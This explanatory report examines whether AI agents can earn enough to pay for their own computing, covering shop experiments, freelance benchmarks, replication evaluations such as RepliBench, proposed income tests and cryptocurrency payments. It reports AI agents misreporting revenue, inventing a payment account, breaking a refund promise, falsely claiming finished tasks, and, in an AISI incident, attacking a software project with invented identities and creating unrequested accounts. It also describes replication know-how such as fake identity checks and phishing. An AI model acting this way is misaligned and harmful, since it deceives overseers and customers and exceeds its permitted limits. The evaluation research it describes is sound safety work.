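OpenLife may understate what agents could do. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, whose standard instructions were not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers removed that text only in late April, about two weeks before the allowance began. The agents also used models that are now well behind the best. But Masumori and colleagues found a weakness that better instructions might not fix. An agent that could solve a problem when given one was much worse at finding problems worth solving for its survival.

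In Masumori and colleagues' records, which run to mid-June, all six agents were receiving the allowance, and sami's sales would have paid for only a few days of computing. This contradicts a claim from X that five of the agents died and sami survived on its earnings. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats the claim but warns readers to treat the details carefully.

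*My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. A developer gave a Claude agent a cheap server and told it to earn money. The agent made nothing in its first 23 days and had made $6.74 by day 41, after more than 200 runs.

| Agent | Reported income | Period | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog agent cited by Qu and colleagues | About $200 | 7 days | $29 |
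| sami | $55 | 85 days | $0.65 |
| agenthustler's agent | $6.74 | 41 days | $0.16 |

Only the blog agent passed $24 a day, and it has the shortest record. Even sami's best week, when it won the $50 contract, would have averaged about $7 a day.

### Running a shop

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs gave an agent a shop in Anthropic's office, so it didn't have to find customers. The agent, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

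Claudius ran its shop badly at first. Anthropic reports that it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer pointed out that Claudius's $3 cola stood next to a fridge of free cola, Claudius didn't change the price.

In the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In a message that Anthropic reproduces, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but understated the remaining gap by about $64. It also set a minimum margin of 50%. If every sale had met that minimum, the shop would have had at least $1,325 left after paying for its stock, enough for 55 days of computing at $24 a day. But the shop had free premises, free labour and customers who worked for Anthropic, the company that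 made the model.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, which tests the same skills in a simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays a small daily fee for its vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. That is a profit of about $20.50 a day, slightly less than a modest agent's computing bill, though developers have released much stronger models since.

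Outside a simulation, the model might not have kept all of that profit. Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. A real customer could complain to the card company, which might take the money back and eventually close the seller's account.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, including a café in Sweden that passed a labour authority inspection, according to Fortune (2026). Its co-founder Lukas Petersson expects companies with almost no human staff to undercut existing firms, but thinks senior executives will remain. This fits the ownership view better than the low-bar view, since someone would still own the business and collect the profit.

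### Can agents do work that clients would pay for?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files needed and the work a professional delivered.

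An agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The 2.5% that Qu and colleagues cite is well out of date. It was the best score in October 2025, when an agent called Manus achieved it. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026 (Import AI, 2026), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) later reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

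Some of the improvement came from giving agents better tools and more time. The Decoder reports that in the July tests each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. A self-funding agent could use the same method but would have to pay for both agents.

### What failed projects cost

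The automation rate doesn't include what the agent spends. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the July tests limited spending to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. At a success rate of 41.3%, an agent pays for about 2.4 attempts for each project a client accepts. The median project in the index paid $200.

| Spending per attempt | Spending per accepted project | Left from a $200 fee |
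|---|---|---|
| $26.54 | $64 | $136 |
| $50 | $121 | $79 |
| $150 | $363 | A loss of $163 |

The $26.54 figure comes from *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026), which reports Fable 5.2's cost per task on a different set of tests. Freelance projects could easily cost more, since the professionals took a median of 11.5 hours to complete them. Still, an agent that spent $50 per attempt and had one $200 project accepted each week would make $79 a week after paying for its failed attempts. It would lose money if it spent $150 per attempt.

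The average project paid about $633, much more than the median, but the projects agents can complete may pay less than average. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value. Early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data displays, and other agents can offer the same work just as cheaply.

### What the freelance score leaves out

Agents in the test don't have to find clients. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, while an agent with a new account would have no job history to show. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. They made sure each brief contained enough information to finish the job, whereas real clients often leave something out or change their minds.

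Failures would also hurt an agent's reputation. If an agent delivered 100 projects at Fable 5.2's success rate, about 59 would be worse than a professional's work. Some clients would refuse to pay, and bad reviews would make the next job harder to win. In the test, one failure has no effect on the next project.

An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work if it could tell which work was good. AI judges have been unreliable at this. 新智元 reports that in July they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

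A human owner could do this checking cheaply. Trained evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a piece of work, though they had the professional's version to compare it with. At that speed, an owner would spend about 28 minutes for each accepted project, which would cost less than $12 at $25 an hour. The checking would probably cost less than the bad reviews, so an agent with an owner has an advantage over one without.

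Results from ordinary office work are less encouraging than the freelance score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. A freelance client may accept lower-quality work than an employer would, but an agent that ran its own business would have to do many ordinary tasks with nobody to correct it.

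### How much work do agent marketplaces offer?

Some marketplaces let agents register without pretending to be people. In March 2026, sami surveyed these marketplaces during its first week. *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?* (sami openlife, 2026) lists 931 agents, 2,700 jobs and $16,300 of total business on the NEAR AI Agent Market. That is about $6 a job, so an agent could cover $24 a day with four jobs. For all 931 agents to earn that much, the marketplace would have to handle more than $22,000 a day, which exceeds its total business to date.

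sami found a $5 writing job there but couldn't bid because its payout account wasn't ready. Another marketplace offered $9 to $21 for promoting things on social media, mostly to accounts with at least 1,000 followers. sami had none.

Software bounties, which pay whoever solves a listed programming problem, were open to anyone and drew heavy competition. One $50 bounty had attracted 249 proposed solutions. If each had an equal chance, an attempt was worth 20 cents on average, enough to pay for about three steps of Fable 5.2's work at the cached price of just under 6 cents a step. An agent could still do well if it programmed much better than its competitors, but many of them can rent the same model.

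These marketplaces may have grown since March. More jobs would help agents only if the number of jobs grew faster than the number of agents, and an agent takes minutes to set up.

### Trading and betting

An agent can trade all day without having to find customers, but it needs capital. It would need $43,800 to earn $24 a day at a return of 20% a year, which few professional investors sustain. With OpenLife's $600, it would have to make 4% every day to earn the same amount.

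Language models have had mixed results trading with real money. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts that allow large bets on price changes. After about two weeks, two were ahead, the best by about 22%, and the other four had lost roughly 30% or more. The winner earned far more than its computing would have cost. But with six models making large bets for two weeks, one could easily finish well ahead by luck.

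Qu and colleagues cite several research systems that use language models to trade. Researchers usually test such systems on past prices, which can make the systems look better than they are. The model's training data may include information about what happened next, and simulated trades don't move the price as real trades can.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have the same problem with capital. Suppose an agent finds bets that cost 50 cents, pay $1 if they win, and win 55% of the time. It makes 10% on average, so it has to stake $240 a day to earn $24. If an agent with $600 puts each day's $240 on a single event, it has a 20% chance of losing its first two bets, which would leave it with $120 before paying for any computing. Many small bets on unrelated events would be safer, but the agent would have to find that many mispriced bets every day, and other traders are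 looking for them too.

A successful trading agent would also be hard to identify from outside. Its owner would want to keep a profitable method secret, while people who sell trading software benefit from advertising lucky results. The lack of a well-documented success is therefore weaker evidence of failure in trading than in freelance work.

### What would count as the first clear case?

A convincing test would have to run much longer than the agent's starting money would last. An agent with $600 that spends $24 a day can run for 25 days without earning anything. To run for a year and finish with the same $600, it would have to earn $8,760. Its accounts should list computing at the price any other customer would pay.

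The income should also come from people who want what the agent sells. The only person who bought a book from sami paid for essays about "living AI", and sami asked its blog's readers to buy its work to keep it running. Such sales are partly donations to an unusual experiment, and they would probably stop if thousands of agents asked for the same help. Repeat purchases by ordinary customers would be better evidence.

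Researchers would have to report every agent they launched. If each of 18,000 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of lasting a year by luck, about 18 would last that long, and their stories would be much easier to find than those of the rest.

Judged on money alone, Spore.fun's original agent comes closest to funding itself, since it held enough to pay for years of modest computing. But its developers built the platform, repaired the launches and sold it the computing. A clear case would be an agent that still paid its bills a year after the people who launched it stopped adding money, fixing faults and opening accounts.

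## What do replication evaluations test about earning money?

Replication evaluations test whether an AI agent could copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. The published ones mostly test whether an agent can open accounts, move money and rent servers. They barely test whether it could earn the money, although an early definition of replication listed earning money first.

### Money in the 2023 tests

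The team that later became METR published its definition in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called an AI system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it could do four things by itself:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power
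- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a standard that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen a model. Anyone can then get the weights for free, and paying for computing becomes one of the main obstacles.

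The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. None of the tasks required an agent to earn money, but two came close. In one, the agent had to set up a Bitcoin wallet that could send and receive payments. In the other, it had to get a student's university password with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and a researcher intercepted the emails and decided how the student would respond. Even if the agent had fully succeeded, it would have obtained only a password, which a criminal would still have to turn into money.

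The agents managed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run the researchers describe, a GPT-4 agent took more than 100 actions. It researched a different person with the same name and made an unconvincing copy of the login page. It then failed to put the page online because it gave up at one hosting company's security check and kept clicking the wrong part of another's site.

Agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so for most tasks the researchers supplied the accounts, including the cloud account for renting a server. They also gave the phishing agent a debit card. This let the researchers test other skills separately, but the operators of real schemes have to work hard to get such accounts and cards.

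Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that should all be easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that fails most of them is very unlikely to be able to replicate. One that passes them might still be unable to pay its bills. The tests were informative in 2023 because the agents failed, but they become less informative about income as agents improve.

### How RepliBench tests an agent's resources

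The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a much larger set of tests in 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four areas: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. It breaks each area into smaller abilities and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families.

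Obtaining resources means getting the money or computing needed to run new copies. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement describes several of the tests that bear on this:

- signing up for Amazon's cloud service, including email and text-message verification
- renting a suitable server from a cloud company
- creating a Bitcoin wallet and sending a payment
- passing a simple identity check with a made-up photo and matching identity document
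- persuading simulated people to hand over money.

Only the last of these brings in money, and it resembles fraud or begging more than freelance work or advertising. The others test whether an agent could use money it already had.

The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment separated from other systems. Where possible, AISI replaced payment companies and cloud providers with simulated versions. This protects the public and gives every model the same test. But a simulated cloud provider doesn't lose money when it accepts a bad customer, so the test lacks a real provider's financial incentive to review the account a week later.

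Black and colleagues scored the tasks with a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. For a single task, a score of 50% requires a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. An agent with that success rate would need about 15 attempts for each success, so if an attempt cost $2, each success would cost about $30.

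Giving a model ten tries makes sense in a safety test, because an agent that rarely succeeds could still do harm. But it is too generous for estimating income, because the break-even condition includes the cost of failed attempts, and a real bank might block an applicant long before the tenth fake document.

The models handled cryptocurrency and cloud companies' websites well. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money but failed the identity check completely. Many of their fake documents were crude drawings made with image-editing code. AISI concluded that the models would have serious trouble using ordinary banks unless people helped them, but it expected better results soon because image generators had improved since the tests.

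An API-only agent could manage with fewer of these abilities, since it doesn't need its model's weights. The most relevant areas for it are resources and persistence, but it also needs a provider willing to keep selling it access.

### Scores since then

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified tasks that involved getting computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

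AISI still thought the models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The 60% can't be compared directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 families out of 20, because it covers fewer evaluations and measures something different.

None of the posts listed on AISI's blog by late October 2026 include newer RepliBench scores, which makes the latest public scores more than a year old. Agents have improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index over that time, so current models would probably score higher on RepliBench too.

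Other replication tests also leave out earning. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents manage services on a group of servers, for example by balancing the load between machines. An agent that decides to make another copy uses computing power that the researchers have already provided. *SOCK* (2025) criticises earlier studies for giving too little attention to "funding for compute", among other practical limits, but its own tasks consist of commands on a controlled computer. The eight models it tested succeeded on 65% of the combinations of model and task.

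METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but couldn't keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Such an operation would run on the company's own computers, so it wouldn't need an income.

Developers also publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of sabotage and other dangerous capabilities. The business journalist Sherry reports that the card also includes record results on Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business. That test measures whether a model can make money, but it gives the agent a business to run. It can't show whether an agent with only a server and a wallet could find a business worth starting.

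### What real schemes need and the tests leave out

Real schemes need something to offer, an audience, accounts, a way to get paid and a way to recover when a platform shuts part of the scheme down. The replication tests cover some of these much more thoroughly than others.

| What a scheme needs | How real operators got it | What the replication tests include |
|---|---|---|
| Content | AutoBait's generated slide shows, Smith's AI-made songs | Very little, such as the email and login page in the 2023 phishing task |
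| Audience | Google's recommendations, bought visitors, Fengwo's TV boxes | Simulated people to persuade, but no task that AISI describes involves finding an audience |
| Accounts | Fengwo's ad accounts in the names of people and shell companies | A simulated cloud sign-up; the 2023 researchers supplied most accounts |
| Payout | Smith's bank account and contracts with distributors | A cryptocurrency wallet and payment, and a simulated identity check |
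| Survival after closure | Fengwo's new websites, Smith's appeals | Keeping control of machines, but no task that AISI describes involves restoring lost income |

Replication evaluations don't test whether an agent can produce content, but this matters little because plenty of other evidence shows that AI can do so cheaply. Leaving out the search for an audience is much more serious. RepliBench's persuasion task supplies a simulated person to persuade, whereas most new websites have almost no visitors. OpenLife's agent sami had plenty to sell but found almost no buyers. An agent could pass every resource test that AISI describes and have the same problem.

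The account tests are also too short to measure how long accounts stay open. If an agent passed the sign-up test every time but the platform had, say, a 5% chance of closing each account every week, only about 7% of the accounts would still be open after a year. A test that ended at sign-up would give this agent the same perfect score as one whose accounts lasted for years.

The cryptocurrency task is much closer to real conditions, because a wallet works the same way whether a person or a program holds the key. The agent still has to find customers who will pay into it. An agent that depends on advertising companies or music distributors can be paid only in ways those companies allow.

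A scheme's network can also keep working while the scheme earns nothing, as happened with ZeroAccess's click fraud for months after the police operation. A persistence test that checked only whether the network still worked would have counted this as a success. An agent in that position with no other income or savings would have stopped paying its bills within days.

### Do the scores overstate or understate what agents can do?

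The main reason to think the scores overstate agents' abilities is that nobody in the tests tries to stop the agents. Real platforms compare accounts, look for unusual patterns and change their checks when a trick becomes common. People who have seen similar tricks also respond differently from a language model playing a potential victim.

In July 2026, an accident during a cybersecurity test at AISI provided a rare comparison. AISI had given agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer noticed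 that it was malicious and refused.

The models in RepliBench had some success with simulated people, while this newer model failed with a real person. The comparison is rough, because a software maintainer has good reason to be suspicious and the agent was asking for something unusual. AISI also says that several attempts came close to succeeding. But simulated victims are a poor guide to how many real people would pay.

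The same incident suggests that tests with simulated accounts may understate what agents can now do. One agent left behind accounts and instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. In 2023 agents often couldn't register for an email account, but by 2026 some were sharing working accounts that nobody had asked them to create.

Scores can also be too low because models avoid some of the work. AISI found that some models in RepliBench claimed to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Kinniment and colleagues had dealt with refusals by rewriting them, which they did ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. A criminal could also get around refusals, by choosing a model that rarely refuses or modifying one with public weights.

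The tests understate agents' abilities even more by giving them few chances to pay people for help. A model that can't pass an identity check scores zero on that task, but an agent with money could offer to pay someone to open the account. If the helper charged $100 and the account lasted 20 days, the cost would be $5 a day, and the agent would have to earn $29 a day instead of $24. Black and colleagues allow for this when they write that the ability to replicate could emerge soon "with human assistance".

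Qu and colleagues give the example of RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. An agent could also seek human help in one of the 2023 tasks, which was to count the dogs in a picture. The researchers expected that it might delegate this to a person, but they generally intercepted messages to real people, so they couldn't find out what a helper would charge or whether the helper would cheat the agent.

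An agent's spending limit also affects its score. AISI has reported that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing. A safety test should therefore have a generous budget, since a determined operator might spend heavily. In an income test, however, extra computing has to pay for itself. An agent that spent $50 on computing to earn $20 from a job would raise its success rate but lose $30.

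The public scores probably understate how well current models can set up servers, wallets and simple accounts, because the tested models are old and had little opportunity to hire help. The scores give almost no evidence for or against a model's ability to earn income, because a model could move from 60% to 100% on these tasks without getting any better at finding customers.

### How to test net income

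A better test would let agents do lawful work for real customers and measure what remains after all the costs. Over a fixed period, net income would be

N = R − C − wH

R is the money customers pay, after refunds. C is everything the agent spends, including failed attempts and replacement accounts. H is the number of hours people spend helping it, and w is what an hour of that help would cost.

Suppose an agent takes in $3,000 over 90 days and spends $2,160 on computing and $300 on tools and accounts, leaving $540. If researchers spent 20 hours helping it and their time was worth $25 an hour, its net income would be $40. With 30 hours of help, it would have lost $210. If the researchers worked for free, the agent's bank balance would be the same in both cases.

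The researchers would need to decide what counts as help. Someone who only checks that the agent obeys the law isn't running its business. But a supervisor who blocks an embarrassing email may also keep the agent from losing a customer, so the researchers should record every action that a supervisor blocks or changes. They could then estimate how much worse the agent would have done alone.

Each agent could start with $2,160, enough for 90 days at $24 a day, and run for up to a year. Researchers could help with accounts and repair faults for the first three months, then keep supervising the agent without helping it. An agent that made money only during the first three months would support the ownership view. One that kept earning for the next nine months would be much stronger evidence for the low-bar view.

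A second group of agents could get an hour of business help a week throughout the year. If that hour raised an agent's income by much more than $25, people would have good reason to own such agents, and agents without owners would have trouble competing with owned ones.

The test should also include account closures. On a random day, researchers could suspend one of the agent's sales accounts, with the marketplace's agreement, and measure how long its income took to recover through other lawful channels. If an agent typically earned for 30 days and then spent 10 days recovering, it would earn on only 75% of days and would need $32 on each of them to average $24 a day. Repeated closures would show whether the agent got faster at recovering or ran out of places to sell.

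Thirty agents would cost at most $64,800 in starting money, plus the supervisors' wages, but such a small test couldn't rule out rare successes. If none of the 30 broke even, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 18,000 agents that registered with Automaton would have supported themselves. Lowering that upper limit from 10% to 1% would take about 300 agents, and more if they all used the same model and tended to make the same mistakes.

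Researchers should take income figures from payment companies rather than from the agents. AISI found cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations, and an agent under pressure to make money could invent a sale or buy its own product. Researchers should also leave out sales that are really donations.

### Legal and ethical limits

Researchers can't run the most worrying version of this test, because it would defraud real people. They could test parts of it with consent, as Kinniment and colleagues did with the student. An advertising company could buy ads on its own system and see whether an agent's fake traffic got past its filters. These tests would show whether an agent could get past particular defences, but not what a criminal business would earn in a year, so the evidence on net income would come mostly from lawful work.

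Even lawful work creates legal problems. Qu and colleagues point out that courts hold an AI system's developers or operators responsible for what it does, and in this test the researchers would be the operators. They would have to hold the payout accounts, pay any taxes and compensate customers for bad work, so the test couldn't show whether an agent could open those accounts without human backing.

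The agents would also have to follow each platform's rules. GitHub, which hosts software projects, confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's July incident had broken its terms of service. Researchers could use marketplaces that accept AI agents, or get permission from other marketplaces in advance. They should also tell customers that an AI is doing the work. Both precautions would make the results less realistic, because an agent that posed as a person on a large freelance site might find more customers.

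The July incident also shows how supervision can fail. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test in real time. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. The security team noticed them only on 28 July, when it detected unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

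In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks may push agents towards breaking rules, though some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were correct. An agent running out of money in a market with no customers is in a similar position. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to keep its income up may drift into illegal work because it pays better. Researchers should therefore let an agent go bankrupt without punishment and tell it plainly that closing down is an acceptable result.

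AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluations by October, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and redesigned tests. An income test would need at least these protections, plus a list of permitted websites, a spending limit and a ban on the agent copying itself.

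Researchers could avoid most of the danger by simulating everything. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models simulated the outside world. This works for finding out what an agent would try to do, but it is much less useful for measuring income, because a simulated customer can agree to a price without spending any money.

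Publishing a detailed account of a profitable method would help anyone who wanted to launch thousands of similar agents, and the resulting competition could quickly make the method unprofitable. Researchers could instead publish each agent's income, costs and hours of help, and share the methods only with the platforms involved.

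## Can an agent be paid without a person behind it?

An AI agent can already receive and spend cryptocurrency without giving anyone's name, but few customers pay agents that way. Most of the documented income in advertising, music and freelance work goes to people and companies that have passed an identity check. To get a share of it, an agent will usually need a human helper, who may not know that an AI is involved.

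### Where the money needs a name

Suppose an agent's website earns $100 from ads and the agent wants to spend it on computing. The law lets only legal persons, meaning people and organisations such as companies, own property, sign contracts and be sued. The agent would need a legal person at several points:

- The advertising company wants an account holder who can accept its terms, and normally checks that holder's identity before paying.
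- If the company is American, it also collects a tax form with the payee's name and usually a taxpayer number.
- The bank that receives the payment asks for identity documents, or for a company's registration papers and the names of its owners.
- The cloud provider wants a customer who can agree to a contract, and usually a payment card, which comes from a bank.

An agent doing freelance work would avoid the advertising company but would need a marketplace profile, and large marketplaces check freelancers' identities too. Setting up a company wouldn't help much. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that even a shell company or trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries, as Fengwo's presumably did.

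Xu argues that cryptocurrency removes all these obstacles. In Xu's proposed economy, agents would no longer need people "to open bank accounts, sign contracts, or process payments". They would earn cryptocurrency from customers and spend it directly on computing.

### How an agent gets paid in cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency wallet is controlled by a private key, a secret number that any program can generate for itself. Whoever has the key can sign payments from the wallet. The computers that maintain the blockchain, the public record of payments, check the signature but not the signer's identity.

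Most cryptocurrencies change too much in value to be practical for paying routine bills, so agents mostly use stablecoins. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Transactions Rose to Record $33 Trillion in 2025* (2026) describes these as cryptocurrencies designed to match the price of another asset, usually the US dollar. Agents mainly use USDC, which is issued by the company Circle.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a standard called x402 in May 2025 so that programs could pay each other over the web. Coinbase's *How x402 works* sets out the procedure. If an agent charged 2 cents to check software for errors, a sale would go roughly like this:

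1. A customer's program sends some code to the agent's server and asks for a check.
2. The server replies that payment is required, and gives the price and the wallet to pay.
3. The customer's program signs a 2-cent payment and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller, confirms that the payment is valid.
5. The agent checks the code.
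6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server sends the customer the results.

Neither side has to give a name at any step. The facilitator doesn't hold the money, according to Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and sellers don't have to use one. Card payments wouldn't work for a 2-cent check, because a card processor's minimum fee is about 30 cents, according to Xu. The agent would still need to sell 1,200 checks a day to earn $24.

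The harder problem is trust, since a customer can't sue an agent that takes the money and delivers nothing. Xu's solution is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the customer's payment and releases it when the agent proves it has done the job. This works for a calculation that another program can verify, but not for a logo or an article, because somebody has to judge whether the result is any good.

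### What computing can an agent buy this way?

Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, among the providers that accept cryptocurrency. In December 2024, OpenRouter offered a way for programs to buy model use with no person involved, and advertised it to developers who wanted to build an agent that could "fund its own intelligence" (*Crypto Payments API*, 2024). OpenRouter has since removed this feature because Coinbase withdrew the service it relied on. Customers can still pay in cryptocurrency through a web page, which an agent might be able to use. An agent that relied on the old method would have had to find another way to pay before its credit ran out.

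Newer services come closer to Xu's vision. NanoGPT, another reseller of models, accepts x402 payments for some requests without an account. In May 2026 the Solana Foundation (2026), which supports the Solana blockchain, launched Pay.sh with Google Cloud. It lets agents pay in stablecoins, without opening a Google account, for Google's Gemini models and for Cloud Run, which runs programs on Google's computers. However, every request passes through a gateway that applies usage limits and access controls, so the gateway's operator could presumably refuse a particular wallet.

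Other companies have added cryptocurrency payment but kept a person in charge. Cloudflare lets customers pay by card or in USDC (*Stablecoin payments*). Amazon Web Services lets agents buy data and tools as they work, but a developer connects the wallet and sets a spending limit, according to its *Agents that transact* (2026). Verdict, a technology news site, reports that a user must also authorise the agent before it can spend.

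Sellers face more checks than buyers. The payment company Stripe can collect x402 payments for a seller, but its *Machine payments* describes this as a service for businesses with a Stripe account. Agents can search Circle's marketplace for services without an account, but Circle checks every seller's listing for links to sanctions. An agent can avoid both companies by accepting payments directly, though customers may then have trouble finding it.

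An API-only agent that already has cryptocurrency can therefore buy at least some model use without naming anyone. Xu's claim about how the agent would earn that cryptocurrency is much weaker.

### How much money do agents move?

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. The running total rose from about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

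Dollar totals for x402 payments vary widely because analysts count different things. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain firm TRM Labs, counts payments on three blockchains that went through known x402 facilitators. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment on five blockchains that uses the same kind of signature as x402, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

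| What the figure includes | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments with this kind of signature | August 2026 | $2.59 billion | Bitquery |
| The same, without one service that moves money between blockchains | August 2026 | $317 million | Bitquery |
| Payments through known x402 facilitators | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | Hodge |
| The same, without self-payments and other suspicious patterns | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million | Hodge |
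| Payments that look like the work of AI agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | $0.15 million to $1.9 million | Hodge |

The last row is a range because a blockchain doesn't record whether an AI agent or a simple script signed a payment. Hodge's looser test counts any wallet that makes small payments of varying size. The stricter test also requires the wallet to do this for months, and either to pay more than one seller or to appear in a public register of agents. Both tests could miss an agent that buys the same service at the same price every time.

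By Hodge's estimate, agents have recently spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. If all of that had gone to other agents, it would have covered computing for about 7 to 15 modest agents at $24 a day each. The number of agents making payments peaked in mid-2026 and then fell. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, still expects exponential growth as more sites accept such payments.

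Much of the early x402 spending, in late 2025, looked like speculators creating meme coins, according to Hodge. Bitquery found that two repeating patterns made up 83% of the agent-sized payments it counted in 2026. In one, a single wallet paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. If the same person controls both the wallet and the address, those payments aren't income for anyone.

According to Bitquery, the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August, enough for two and a half hours of computing at $1 an hour. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers made another sale in August. But nearly all of the 95 busiest sellers, those with at least 1,000 payments in July, were still trading a month later. Even so, the median payment on Base was about 0.6 cents, and at that size 1,000 payments would bring in only $6.

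Solana looks more like a real market. On one day in August, Bitquery counted 869,392 payments there of a cent or less, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them. These payments were worth at most about $8,700, which would have supported roughly 360 modest agents if agents had received all the money. Bitquery warns that the count includes spam and other transfers that aren't sales.

Most of the money agents spend seems to come from people. Grigera Naón describes developers giving their agents an allowance, and reports that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Some of those deposits could be earnings, but Chainalysis takes them as a sign that developers are paying for ongoing work. An agent on an allowance is not self-funding, even if nobody approves each purchase.

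### Can anyone freeze an agent's money?

Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain itself, but the company that issues a stablecoin can block an address from moving that coin. The agent would still have its key and see its balance, but couldn't spend the coin. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value used USDC, so its issuer, Circle, has this power over most agents.

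The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US law on stablecoins, requires approved issuers to be able to block and freeze transactions that break the law and to carry out lawful orders. Regulators have proposed detailed rules on what this involves, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* reports that Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses over those three years. Tether, which issues the rival stablecoin USDT, froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses. Circle acted mainly on orders from courts or regulators, according to crypto.news' *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*.

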